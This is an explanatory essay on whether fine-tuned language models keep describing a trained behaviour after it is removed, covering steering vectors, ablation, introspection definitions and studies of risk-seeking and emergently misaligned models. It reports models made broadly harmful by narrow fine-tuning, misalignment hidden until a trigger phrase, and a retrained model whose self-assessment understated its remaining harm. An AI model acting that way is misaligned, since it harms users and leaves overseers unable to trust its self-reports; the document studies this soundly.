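# Do language models keep describing a behaviour after it has been removed, and what would that show about introspection?

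## What the question is and how removing a behaviour can test it

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to continue text. Developers can give a model new habits by training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, a step called fine-tuning. The model can often describe such a habit when asked, even though none of the training examples named it. Researchers call this ability behavioural self-awareness. A model's statements about its own behaviour, goals or training are its self-reports, and where they come from is an open question. The model may have some access to the internal state that drives its behaviour, or it may produce a true description in some other way.

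In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, to take risks with money, for example to prefer a large reward at 50% odds to a smaller certain one. When they asked it questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", the model described itself as risk-seeking. Suppose someone then trained the model to stop making risky choices, a step their experiment did not include, until it gambled no more often than it did before fine-tuning. How should it answer the same questions now?

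After two rounds of fine-tuning in opposite directions, the accurate answer to a question about the model's present preference is the same as it was before either round. But another question tells the model that it was fine-tuned on lotteries and asks which way the training pushed it. "Towards risk" is still half true as an answer to that question, because one of the two rounds did push it that way. A surviving report is a self-report that stays the same after the behaviour has disappeared or greatly shrunk. Such a report is not necessarily a mistake, and whether it is depends largely on how the question is worded.

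### Putting a behaviour in and taking it out

Fine-tuning can adjust every weight in the network. A cheaper method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small added set, the adapter. Take a layer whose weight matrix W has d rows and k columns, and let x be its input. With the adapter in place, the layer computes

h = (W + (α/r)·BA)x

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a scaling constant. The number r is the adapter's rank, which measures its capacity. W holds dk numbers and the adapter only r(d + k): with d and k both at 4,000, that is 16 million against 8,000 for an adapter of rank 1.

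Deleting the adapter restores the original model exactly. This is useless as a test because it removes everything the training did, including the model's description of the behaviour. A useful test has to remove the behaviour and leave the rest of the trained model unchanged.

The obvious way to try to remove a behaviour is to fine-tune the model further on examples of the opposite behaviour. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) separates two meanings of "removed". Untraining is meant to produce the model that would exist if it had never seen a particular set of examples, while unlearning is meant to produce the one that would exist if it had never seen any example of the behaviour. After untraining on a thousand examples of gambling, a model may still gamble, because it can generalise from examples outside that set. If it then reports that it gambles, the report is correct.

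Researchers can also leave the weights alone and edit the network while it runs. A model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token. These vectors are its activations. The usual place to edit them is the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and adds to. One operation adds a direction:

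x becomes x + a·v

Here v is a steering vector and a is the strength of the push. A negative a pushes the model away from whatever v represents. In the standard method, v is the difference between the model's average activations under two contrasting conditions, such as instructions to take risks and instructions to avoid them. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) mostly follows this method. Steering is useful because an experimenter can apply the same vector at the same strength while the model gambles and while it fills in a questionnaire.

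The other operation projects a direction out:

x becomes x − (x·q)q, where q has length 1

The dot product x·q is a number that measures how far x extends along q. If x is (3, 4) and q is (1, 0), then x·q is 3, and subtracting (x·q)q from x leaves (0, 4). For any x, the new vector has no component along q, because its dot product with q is x·q − (x·q)(q·q), which is 0 since q·q equals 1. This is a form of ablation, the removal of a component or direction to see what depends on it.

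Adding a vector and projecting out a direction fail in different ways. Adding a vector shifts every activation by the same amount, so a push away from risk can be too weak for some activations and too strong for others. Projection removes everything along q, including what was there before fine-tuning, but leaves any part of the behaviour that lies along other directions. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) reports a direction in an open Llama model for one style of response. Adding it raised the style from 0% to 86% of answers, and ablating it cut the natural rate by more than half, while a random direction of equal length changed nothing. The random control makes the result convincing, but a fair amount of the behaviour remained after ablation, so a model that still reported it could be right.

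Some removals eliminate much more of the behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a model that gave misaligned (broadly harmful) answers 17% of the time. Ablating one direction at every layer reduced that rate to 0.25%, but removing the same direction from the adapter's weights instead reduced it only to 13%. The effect of removing a direction seems to depend heavily on where it is removed.

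### Why a true description is weak evidence

Before any removal, the model gambles and says that it gambles. This does not show that it looked inward and found the inclination, because the fine-tuning may have made two separate changes, one to how the model chooses and one to what it says about itself. The team that first trained risk-seeking models of this kind raised this possibility, and Morris and Plunkett (2025) quote them in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. They call the problem causal bypassing, in which an intervention makes a report accurate through a path that does not include the state the report describes. One of their examples is cached knowledge such as "I am risk-seeking", which a model could repeat without consulting anything.

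Testing more models of the same sort would not separate the two explanations. One could fine-tune ten models to take different levels of risk and find that their self-ratings match their choices perfectly, but the training data would still be a common cause of both. To tell the explanations apart, one has to change a model's state while keeping its training data the same.

In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with single neurons. They fine-tuned models, chiefly the small Llama-3.2-1B, to report how active a particular neuron was at a particular token. On fresh text, the reports correlated strongly with the true values. They then overwrote the neuron's value in mid-computation and checked whether the report followed. It often did for neurons in early layers at tokens close to the question, with correlations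 as high as 0.86. For neurons in late layers at tokens further back, the reports did no better than chance, because the model had learned to estimate the value from the surrounding text instead of from the neuron. Training on overwritten values as well as natural ones fixed much of this problem.

A neuron's activation is very different from a taste for risk, and Tang and colleagues concede that their test may be too strict, since other parts of a network sometimes compensate for an overwritten one. Still, the result shows that a report can closely match a state without depending on it at all.

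### What can happen after removal

Once someone has tried to remove the behaviour, there are four possible results.

| | Report gone | Report still present |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour gone** | Both depended on something that the removal changed, which may be one state or two | A surviving report: it does not need whatever the removal took away |
| **Behaviour still present** | The report needs something that the behaviour does not, or the model has learned to withhold it | The removal missed its target and the link remains untested |

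The result in the top left cell is weaker evidence of introspection than it seems. Retraining on cautious choices can teach the model a new self-description, just as the old data taught it the old one. Projection is a narrower change, but the direction q may directly affect both the report and the choice. Removing q would then remove both, even if neither depended on the other.

A report that persists after the behaviour is removed is more informative, because a report that depended on the underlying state should change when that state does. But experimenters measure behaviour, and the state behind it may remain after the behaviour is gone. If retraining has only blocked the last step between an inclination and a choice, the inclination remains and the report may describe it correctly, just as someone who has given up betting can still reasonably call himself a gambler.

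Kocielnik and colleagues list three ways a model's self-reports can fail to match its behaviour. The model may compute the two from different internal representations. It may compute both from one representation, which separate pathways turn into a rating or an action. Or the questionnaire and the task may never have put the model into comparable states. The third possibility makes it harder to claim that a behaviour is gone, since it may be gone only for the kind of prompt the experimenters checked.

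No published experiment seems to have completely removed a trained behaviour and then tracked a self-report that the model was not trained to give, so most of the evidence is indirect. The closest experiment is in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), where researchers retrained harmful models and compared their self-assessments with their behaviour.

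### Two definitions of introspection

Whether any of these results bears on introspection depends on how the word is defined, and the literature has two main definitions. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) says that a model M1 accesses a fact by introspection if M1 reports the fact correctly and a stronger model M2, given M1's training data and the same question, does not report it. "I am GPT-4o from OpenAI" is true when GPT-4o says it, but it is unlikely to count, because the training data or the prompt probably contains it. "I am bad at 3-digit multiplication" might count, provided that M1's training did not include a lot of negative feedback on its multiplication. The definition rules out the training data, and whatever follows from them, as the source of the fact, but it does not otherwise specify how M1 accesses it.

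Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, defines introspection by how a model's description of its own state is caused. The description must be accurate. It must also be grounded, meaning that it depends causally on the state and would have been different had the state been different. A model that calls itself a transformer because it was trained to say so is accurate but ungrounded. The causal influence must be internal, so a model that works out its state by rereading its own output does not qualify. Finally, the model must represent the fact that it is in the state, not just report the state. Lindsey did not demonstrate this last condition directly.

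Researchers can test grounding while holding the text fixed. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) adopt Lindsey's criteria. They added a vector for a concept at one of ten token positions, or at none, and asked the model which. In the trials with an added vector, three models named the right position 44% to 66% of the time, averaged across answer formats. Uniform guessing among the positions would give 10%.

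Critics of purely causal definitions think they count too many self-reports as introspective. Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, proposed that a self-report is introspective if it is accurate and a causal process links it to the internal state. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with the example of a sleeping subject whose temperature an experimenter takes. On waking, the subject reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The fever caused the report, but anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer. Lindsey's internality condition is meant to exclude cases like this. Song and colleagues therefore require a process more reliable than any that a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less. They asked models to judge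 their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of words is. Models that had just written a "crazy" sentence nearly always answered "high", and models that had written a factual one answered "low", largely regardless of the real setting. They were no better at judging themselves than at judging other models.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the results of tests for such privileged access as mixed. It cites Binder and colleagues' finding that models can predict their own answers better than other models can, and a failure to find any such advantage in judgements of grammar.

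The gambling model's self-reports can meet one definition of introspection and not the other. An M2 given the risky choices in the fine-tuning data could easily identify M1 as risk-seeking, so M1's original self-report fails Binder and colleagues' test however M1 produced it, though it could pass Lindsey's. If an experimenter then projects out the risky direction and M1 begins to call itself cautious, M2 would still predict risk-seeking from the training data. M2 would be wrong, and M1 would pass Binder and colleagues' test. M1 might still fail Lindsey's if the projection changed its self-description directly rather than by changing its disposition.

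If a model still claims to be risk-seeking after that behaviour has been removed, the claim is false about its present conduct, so it is not introspection on that conduct under either definition. It is still evidence about whether the earlier, true report depended on the state that is now gone. At most, removal experiments might show that a model has introspective access, meaning a causal route from an internal state to the report of that state, one that inference from public information could not replace.

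### The retained share

Behaviours and reports seldom vanish outright, so the cells of the table are really matters of degree. The retained share is the part of a trained change that is still present after removal:

retained share = (after − baseline) / (trained − baseline)

The baseline is the value before fine-tuning. A share of 0 means the value returned fully to the baseline, and a share of 1 means the removal had no effect. The numbers below are invented.

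| Invented example | Baseline | Trained | After removal | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices (%) | 30 | 90 | 36 | 6/60 = 0.10 |
| Self-rated appetite for risk (0–100) | 40 | 85 | 76 | 36/45 = 0.80 |

This model has lost 90% of the trained behaviour and kept 80% of the trained description. A share below 0 means the removal overshot, which can easily happen with projection, and a share above 1 means the removal strengthened the trained effect. When the original training moved a measure by only a few points, the denominator is small, so noise can produce almost any value.

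Comparing the two shares also assumes that both measures respond smoothly, which many self-report questions do not allow. Several of the questions Bozoukov and colleagues used ask for a single word. Suppose a model outputs "risk" whenever some internal quantity is above 0.3. A removal that lowers the quantity from 1.0 to 0.4 leaves the answer unchanged, so the report has a retained share of 1 even though it depends on that quantity. Numerical ratings are less prone to this problem, as are the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible answer, which Kocielnik and colleagues use for both the questionnaires and the gambling tasks.

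## Risk-seeking models in which one vector produces both the choices and the description

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) started this line of work with *Tell me about yourself*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on questions with two options, and the answer was always the riskier one. In an example from Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model learns to choose a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50. Both options are worth $50 on average, so the model can't find the answer by comparing average payoffs. The training data contained no words like "risk", but when the researchers asked the model how it makes decisions, it described its approach as "bold" and "risk-seeking".

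The same team also trained a model on 6,000 examples of code with unlabelled security flaws, and it rated the security of its own code at 15 on a scale of 1 to 100. Other models learned to play Make Me Say, a game in which the model has to get a person to say a particular word without using it or revealing the aim. The researchers then asked these models what they wanted the user to say.

Cocola (2025) repeated the risk experiment on GPT-4o, training one model towards risky options and another towards safe ones. The scenarios varied a lot, and one offered a choice between exploring a galaxy with exactly 100 stars and exploring one with either 200 or none. Cocola then told each model that it had a trained attitude to such choices and asked it 100 times to name the attitude in one word. The risk-seeking model most often answered "bold".

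Cocola also trained models on a dataset of lotteries with random payoffs and probabilities. Their choices on new lotteries confirmed that these models had learned their preferences too, but their self-reports were noisy, and the most common word was "optimistic" whichever way they were trained. So a model can learn a behaviour without learning to describe it clearly. This is possibly because the riskier lottery always contained the highest payoff, so a model could learn to look for the biggest number. The scenarios in the other dataset, such as galaxies and investments, have much less in common apart from the risk.

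The model trained on varied scenarios also became more likely to prefer a fast-paced, high-risk career and "alternative conspiracy media", although its training data never mentioned conspiracy theories. These shifts were weaker after the lottery training, which also produced weaker self-reports. Cocola suggests that the self-report is linked to a change of persona, the character that the model plays. This is tentative because it rests on only two datasets, but it fits the idea that the training changed something broader than a rule for choosing.

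### From an adapter to a single vector

OpenAI does not publish GPT-4o's weights, so outside researchers can't inspect what the training changed. *Interim Research Report: Mechanisms of Awareness* describes a replication on Gemma 3 12B, another of Google's open models. The researchers used 288 questions, randomly placing the risky option at A or B, and kept a fifth of the questions for validation. With a LoRA adapter on all layers, the model chose the option it was trained to choose on about 97% of the validation questions. An adapter on a single layer also reached about 97% at most layers between 18 and 28.

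The researchers tested the self-reports with ten questions about the model's attitude to risk, measuring the difference between the logits of the risky and safe answers. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. They left out the usual chat formatting because with it the model tends to answer that it is a language model and has no personality. The fine-tuned models' answers matched the attitude they had learned. Adapters on a single middle layer did almost as well on these questions as adapters on every layer.

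To see what the adapter at layer 22 was doing, they then ran a passage about poetry through the model and recorded how the adapter changed the output of the layer's MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) for each of the roughly 90 tokens. They compared the changes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Apart from the first token, the similarities were all close to 1, so the adapter was adding nearly the same vector at each token even though the text had nothing to do with risk.

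If that is all the adapter does, a vector should be able to replace it. The researchers trained a vector without an adapter and added it to layer 22 at the last token before the answer. The vector did better than the layer-22 adapter on the validation questions.

### Why an adapter ends up acting like a constant vector

The adapter adds (α/r)·B(Ax) to its layer's output. At rank 1, Ax is a single number and B is a single column, so the adapter always adds some multiple of B. The text changes only the multiple's size and sign. This holds before any training, so how closely a rank-1 adapter resembles a fixed steering vector depends only on how much the multiple varies.

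A higher-rank adapter is not limited to adding vectors in one direction. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the full paper from the same Gemma project, used rank-64 adapters, which could in principle add vectors in up to 64 independent directions. It compared the vectors the adapter added at 40 tokens, 20 from a passage about the battle of Trafalgar and 20 from a training question. Nearly all of the 780 pairs had cosine similarities with an absolute value close to 1, which indicates that training had used essentially one of the available directions.

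Wang and colleagues then extracted the direction from the adapter, either by averaging the contributions or by taking their first principal component (the line along which they vary most), and added it to the original model as a steering vector. For risk, steering vectors worked at least as well as the adapters. The extracted vectors also worked to some extent, but less reliably than the adapter, in a very different task, where a model has to say what an unnamed function is after seeing only its inputs and outputs.

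Their "fuzzy hypothesis" is that the original model already represents general concepts such as risk, and that many of its circuits use those representations. On this account, fine-tuning on narrow examples amplifies the concept, which affects every circuit that uses it, including the ones that answer questions about the model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) similarly found that narrow fine-tuning left strong biases in other models' activations, which they could interpret from the first few tokens of random text. A shift that is always on may therefore be common after narrow fine-tuning, rather than specific to risk.

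The vector is not unique, though. The one that the Gemma researchers trained directly had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the one they extracted from the adapter, so the two were about 60 degrees apart. Projecting the trained vector's direction out of the adapter's vector would leave √(1 − 0.5²), or about 87%, of the latter's length. If removal failed, the reason could therefore be only that the experimenter had picked the wrong one of several directions that have the same effect.

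### Recovery in other tasks

Bozoukov and colleagues tested how far the result extends beyond risk. They used rank-1 adapters on a single layer, with a different open model for each type of task, and compared these adapters with much larger ones and with steering vectors. The scores are the share of answers they classified as self-aware.

| What they added to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | Make Me Say, "ring" | Make Me Say, "spring" |
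|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapter, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from the rank-1 adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

On the risk task, every method scores 1.00, so the measure can't detect any difference between them. On the code task, the adapter scored 0.85 and the extracted vector 0.76. Steering with vectors from the risk task, which should not help, scored about 0.2 on the code questions. If we take that as a rough floor, the extracted vector recovered (0.76 − 0.2)/(0.85 − 0.2), or about 86%, of the adapter's gain. Some of the shortfall may arise because the adapter can vary its strength with the input and a constant vector can't. In Make Me Say, the small adapter itself scores lower than the large one, by 12 points for "spring", which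 Bozoukov and colleagues attribute to the complexity of the game.

They say the vectors capture "the full target behavior", but the scores cover only the models' answers about themselves, not how often a steered model wrote insecure code or won the game. So for these tasks there is decent evidence that one vector can produce the description, but much less that it produces the behaviour in the same proportion. The risk experiments on Gemma 3 provide better evidence because they measured both.

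Bozoukov and colleagues also asked whether different tasks share a general self-awareness direction. They trained versions of one model on risk and on code and compared the resulting vectors. The cosine similarities ranged from −0.27 to 0.19. When they projected the code directions out of the risk vectors, steering with what was left still gave self-aware answers 92% to 100% of the time. This second result adds little because the low similarities nearly guarantee it. Even at −0.27, projection leaves 96% of a vector's length. The low similarities are better evidence that no common direction is responsible for both descriptions, and whatever produces "I take risks" after training seems to be mostly specific to risk.

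### Whether one vector means one mechanism

The Gemma researchers then tested whether the model describes itself using the same mechanism it uses to choose. They used four sets of ten questions: questions about the model's own attitude, those questions reworded without "you", choices between risky and safe options in an unfamiliar format, and choices from the validation set. They added the layer-22 vector at each layer in turn, at strengths from 0.001 to 2.048 in both directions, and recorded the layers at which it had an effect.

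The four sets had roughly the same profile across layers. The effect on the self-report questions may have appeared in slightly later layers, but the difference was too small to support a conclusion. Removing "you" also made little difference. The researchers concluded that the model probably has no separate awareness mechanism, at least not in a different set of layers.

The same profile could also come from two separately learned changes. Fine-tuning might teach the model to choose riskily and, more weakly, to describe itself as risky. One vector could carry both changes at different strengths, and adding it would shift both kinds of answer in the same direction at the same layers. The vector moved answers to the self-report questions less than it moved the choices, with or without "you" in the question, as expected if the model learned the self-description more weakly. Removing "you" may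 also be a poor control, because "Which is better, safety or risk?" still asks for a general preference, much like "Which do you prefer?"

The difference in strength is weak evidence, however, because the four sets contain different questions, and a given push could shift one set's logits more for reasons unrelated to self-awareness. Comparing the layers at which each set responds is fairer, and the sets seem to respond at similar layers. This only shows that the two explanations are hard to tell apart in this setting. A behaviour less similar to its own description would make a better test, because choosing the risky option and saying "risk" are already very close.

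Another result from the project makes it more plausible that one vector could produce both the choices and the description. The researchers trained a single vector to make the model take risks when a trigger phrase was present and play safe otherwise. This worked on unseen examples, although the vector was active whether or not the phrase was present. The later layers evidently combine the vector with the rest of the prompt, so the same vector can have different effects on different prompts. The models did not reliably report that they had such a trigger, however. Kocielnik and colleagues, working with different models and vectors, found largely separate directions for what a model reports about risk and what it does.

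The vector could also make a model call itself cautious simply by making words like "cautious" more likely. This would be causal bypassing, since the report would not depend on the model's disposition at all. The Gemma researchers compared the adapter's safety vector with the directions the model uses to score each word in its vocabulary. The closest words included "cautious", "limiting" and "reduction", and the furthest included "thrilling" and "exhilarating". The similarities were small, at most about 0.1, but the words form too consistent a pattern for chance to be a likely explanation.

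Word promotion can't explain the choices, though. The model answers A or B, and the order of the options is random, so the vector has to interact with what the model has understood about them. The vector could still be merely promoting words when the model describes itself. The vector that the researchers trained directly is some evidence against this. Its closest tokens were mostly junk, including "titleImageUrl" and "JDBC", yet Wang and colleagues found that trained vectors also produce the right self-reports. But some of the words nearest to these vectors still concern risk or caution, so the evidence is not conclusive.

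Lindsey interprets the result more generously, arguing that it suggests the awareness comes at least partly from an introspective mechanism, because a vector trained only on choices also changed the model's description of itself. This interpretation has some merit. The model had made no choices in the conversation that it could reread, so the information had to come from inside the network. But the vector could still affect the choices and the description through separate pathways.

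### What subtracting the vector would show

If one vector produces both the choices and the description, taking it away should remove both. Suppose the fine-tuning adds a vector v, and suppose that the logit differences respond roughly in proportion to a push. Then

change in choices = c · v

change in self-report = d · v

where c is the direction to which the choices are most sensitive and d is the same for the self-report. If an experimenter subtracts part of v and leaves a fraction s of it, both changes shrink to s times their original size, so both have a retained share of s. If the experimenter subtracts all of v, both shares are 0.

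This prediction is of limited use because it holds for any c and d. Even if choices and self-reports used entirely unrelated parts of v, subtracting the whole vector would remove both. If a model's single-layer adapter only adds v, subtracting v is equivalent to deleting the adapter.

An informative test would remove only the part of v that affects the choices. In an invented two-dimensional example, the choices depend on the direction c = (1, 0), the self-report depends on d = (0.6, 0.8), and v = (3, 2). The vector changes the choices by 3 and the self-report by 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4. Projecting c out of v leaves (0, 2), which changes the choices by 0 and the self-report by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, a retained share of 0.47. The behaviour is back at its baseline, but almost half of the trained change in the self-report remains, even though one vector produced both. If c and d pointed the same way,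 the projection would remove all of the change in the self-report.

Subtracting the whole vector would be worth trying on a model with adapters in every layer, because removing v at layer 22 would not undo all of the training. If the choices returned to normal but the self-report did not, the report would have to depend on something the training changed elsewhere. The insecure-code model would be another good candidate, since its extracted vector did not quite reproduce the adapter's effect on self-reports. Something else in the adapter may contribute to the description, and subtracting the vector could show whether that alone is enough to produce it.

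None of these papers reports removing a trained behaviour and then asking the model to describe it. Betley and colleagues trained the behaviour in and asked about it. The Gemma researchers applied their vector with both positive and negative signs, but they report no run that subtracted it from a fine-tuned model. Pushing an ordinary model towards caution does not test removal, because the model has no trained habit to remove. Wang and colleagues only added their vectors, and Bozoukov and colleagues projected out the other task's directions but never a task's own. These experiments show that a vector can be enough to produce a self-report, but not whether a trained model needs that vector to keep producing it.

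A short retraining experiment by Cocola comes closest to a removal in this group. Cocola trained a copy of GPT-4o for 16 steps to prefer risky options in the varied scenarios, then for another 16 steps to prefer safe ones. Risk-taking and the wider shift in persona followed similar paths, and both peaked when the risky phase ended. With the lottery data, the two were less closely linked. The persona measure came from questions about topics such as careers and weekend plans, which is related to self-description but isn't the same as asking the model how much risk it takes. The second phase may also simply have taught the model a new character, so the matching fall in risk-taking and persona doesn't necessarily mean that they share a source.

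## Models made harmful by fine-tuning and then retrained

A larger experiment follows the same plan as Cocola's but uses harmful models instead of risk-seeking ones. It relies on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model harmful in general. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when GPT-4o, trained on their insecure-code dataset, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

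Training on bad advice has the same effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When they asked the model trained on incorrect car-maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not have this effect. They think training on incorrect advice strengthens a malicious persona that the model had already learned from its original training data.

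Many models seem resistant to emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that it appeared consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. In most cases, stopping the training earlier avoided it while keeping over 90% of the performance on the trained task.

### How well retraining removes the harm

Emergent misalignment is useful for removal experiments because it seems easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on insecure code and retrained it on secure code. After 35 steps, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Retraining on correct health advice instead left 0.5% misaligned, but that model was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice had apparently suppressed the general harmfulness but left more of the insecure coding in place. With either dataset, some of the broader bad behaviours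 were still above their original level after 180 steps. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports low misalignment after most kinds of retraining in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, whatever had made them harmful.

Some of this apparent ease may come from the datasets. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples were enough to make the model behave well, and it kept behaving well through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could make the retrained model harmful again. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also presents evidence that common fixes can hide harmful behaviour until a trigger appears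 in the prompt. A low harmfulness score after retraining is therefore only moderate evidence that the underlying state has gone.

### Self-assessments before and after retraining

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff tested whether a model's description of itself changes when the model is made harmful and then retrained. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. They trained one copy of each on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and another on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They then trained each harmful copy further on the same kind of questions or tasks, this time with correct answers or secure code. This gave them 15 models, including the three originals. None of the training examples taught the models how to describe themselves.

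They measured three things and converted each to a scale from 0 to 1:

- **Harmfulness.** They gave each model 320 prompts that invite a bad answer, such as a request to explain how to forge a diploma. The model answered each prompt ten times, GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and only the most harmful of the ten counted.
- **Stated intentions.** The model chose between two courses of action in an imagined situation, for example avoiding harm or accepting it when it serves the model's goals.
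- **Self-assessment.** The model said whether it was harmless or harmful, and did the same for five other pairs of traits, such as good or evil and honest or dishonest.

They asked for the self-assessment in four ways and averaged the results. In the first three, the model picked one of two words, gave a number from 0 to 10, or rated its agreement with a statement. The fourth was indirect. They told the model that harmless agents answer in French and harmful agents in German, then asked it an unrelated question and counted the language of its reply as its self-assessment.

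The scores below are for the trivia models, averaged over the three sizes. The intentions and self-assessment scores are for the harmless–harmful pair. The retained shares are calculated from the published scores, each with its own baseline.

| Trivia models | Original | After wrong answers | After correct answers | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.36/0.64 = 0.56 |
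| Stated intentions | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.09/0.92 = 0.10 |
| Self-assessment | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.12/0.60 = 0.20 |

Retraining removed 44% of the harmfulness that fine-tuning had added, and 80% of the added self-assessed harmfulness. The models' self-assessments therefore moved further back towards their original level than their behaviour did, which is the opposite of a self-description outlasting the behaviour. Using all six pairs of traits barely changes this result, with retained shares of 13% for intentions and 17% for self-assessment.

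However, the models behind these averages differ widely. The table below gives the retained share for each model, again calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Harmfulness | Self-assessment, harmless–harmful | Self-assessment, all six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, full | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Trivia, mini | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Trivia, nano | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Code, full | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
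| Code, mini | 0.50 | 1.29 | 1.04 |
| Code, nano | 1.16 | 1.19 | 0.54 |

The full trivia model comes closest to a clean removal of the harmful behaviour. Its harmfulness rose from 0.07 to 0.80 and fell back to 0.18, while its self-assessed harmfulness rose from 0.00 to 0.64 and fell back to 0.00. The behaviour and the self-report rose and fell together, but this can't show whether they depended on the same state or separate ones.

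In the smaller trivia models, the retraining mostly failed to remove the behaviour. The nano model still scored 0.60 for harmfulness, but it rated itself at only 0.17. Anyone who used its self-assessment as a safety check would have concluded that the retraining had worked.

After retraining, the nano code model's harmfulness went from 0.21 to 0.23, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.31). The harmful training had not raised it much, possibly because Vaugrante and colleagues used a much lower learning rate for the nano models. The retained share of 1.16 means little because its denominator is that small increase. The model's self-assessment on all six pairs fell from 0.35 to 0.23, although its behaviour had not improved.

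Only the mini code model's self-description appears to have survived retraining. Its harmfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.32, while its self-assessment over all six pairs barely changed, from 0.28 to 0.29. But these scores seem unreliable, because the published standard deviations for the retrained model are 0.00 on all six pairs, even though the averages range from 0.19 to 0.44. Four different ways of asking are very unlikely to give identical scores on every pair, so some of the formats may be missing, or the table may contain an error. More than half of the harmfulness also remained, so the model would have been right to still call itself somewhat harmful.

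### Why the report may recover more than the behaviour

Part of the gap in the trivia models probably comes from how the researchers scored harmfulness. A score based on the worst of ten answers falls slowly when bad answers become rarer. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability p each time, the chance of at least one in ten tries is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

At p = 0.5 this is 0.999, and at p = 0.05 it is 0.40. Retraining could therefore reduce harmful answers by 90% but lower the score by only 60%. The self-assessment is an average over all of a model's answers, so it does not lag in this way.

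A rough correction suggests this isn't the whole explanation. If the trivia scores of 0.07, 0.71 and 0.43 were the proportions of prompts with at least one harmful answer in ten, the rates per answer would be about 0.7%, 11.6% and 5.5%, and the retained share would be 0.43. That is lower than 0.56 but still about twice the share for self-assessment. The correction assumes every prompt is equally likely to produce a harmful answer, which is surely false, so the true figure could be quite different.

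The remaining harm may also have a different cause from the harm produced by the first training. The original models would mostly refuse the prompts or answer them with care. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), citing earlier work, note in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning can weaken this caution even when the data are harmless. Vaugrante and colleagues had no comparison model trained only on correct trivia, and such a model might also score well above 0.07. If so, the retrained models would have lost their malicious tendency but been left with a weaker habit of refusing, and "harmless" would be a more defensible self-description than the score of 0.43 implies.

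The trivia models may call themselves harmful only because their harmful training taught them to answer short questions wrongly. The original models answer "harmless" when asked whether they are harmless or harmful, so a model with this habit could answer "harmful" without representing anything about its own conduct. If so, training on correct answers would quickly bring back "harmless", even if the model continued to give dangerous advice.

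Results from another questionnaire in the same study fit this explanation. Vaugrante and colleagues asked the models to rate 36 statements about six moral foundations, such as care, loyalty and purity. They scored the ratings by whether they leaned towards or away from the side that the original model favours when it describes its own morals. After training on wrong trivia, the full model's average crossed the midpoint on all six foundations, and after retraining it crossed back on all six. The wrong-trivia training had moved its answers away from the original model's favoured side on four foundations, but towards it on equality and purity. A habit of giving the opposite answer would produce this mixture, while a malicious character would not obviously do so. The smaller models do not show the pattern clearly, so the evidence is limited. One could test the idea by asking the trivia models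 whether a well-known charity is harmless or harmful. If they also called the charity harmful, their answers about themselves would tell us very little.

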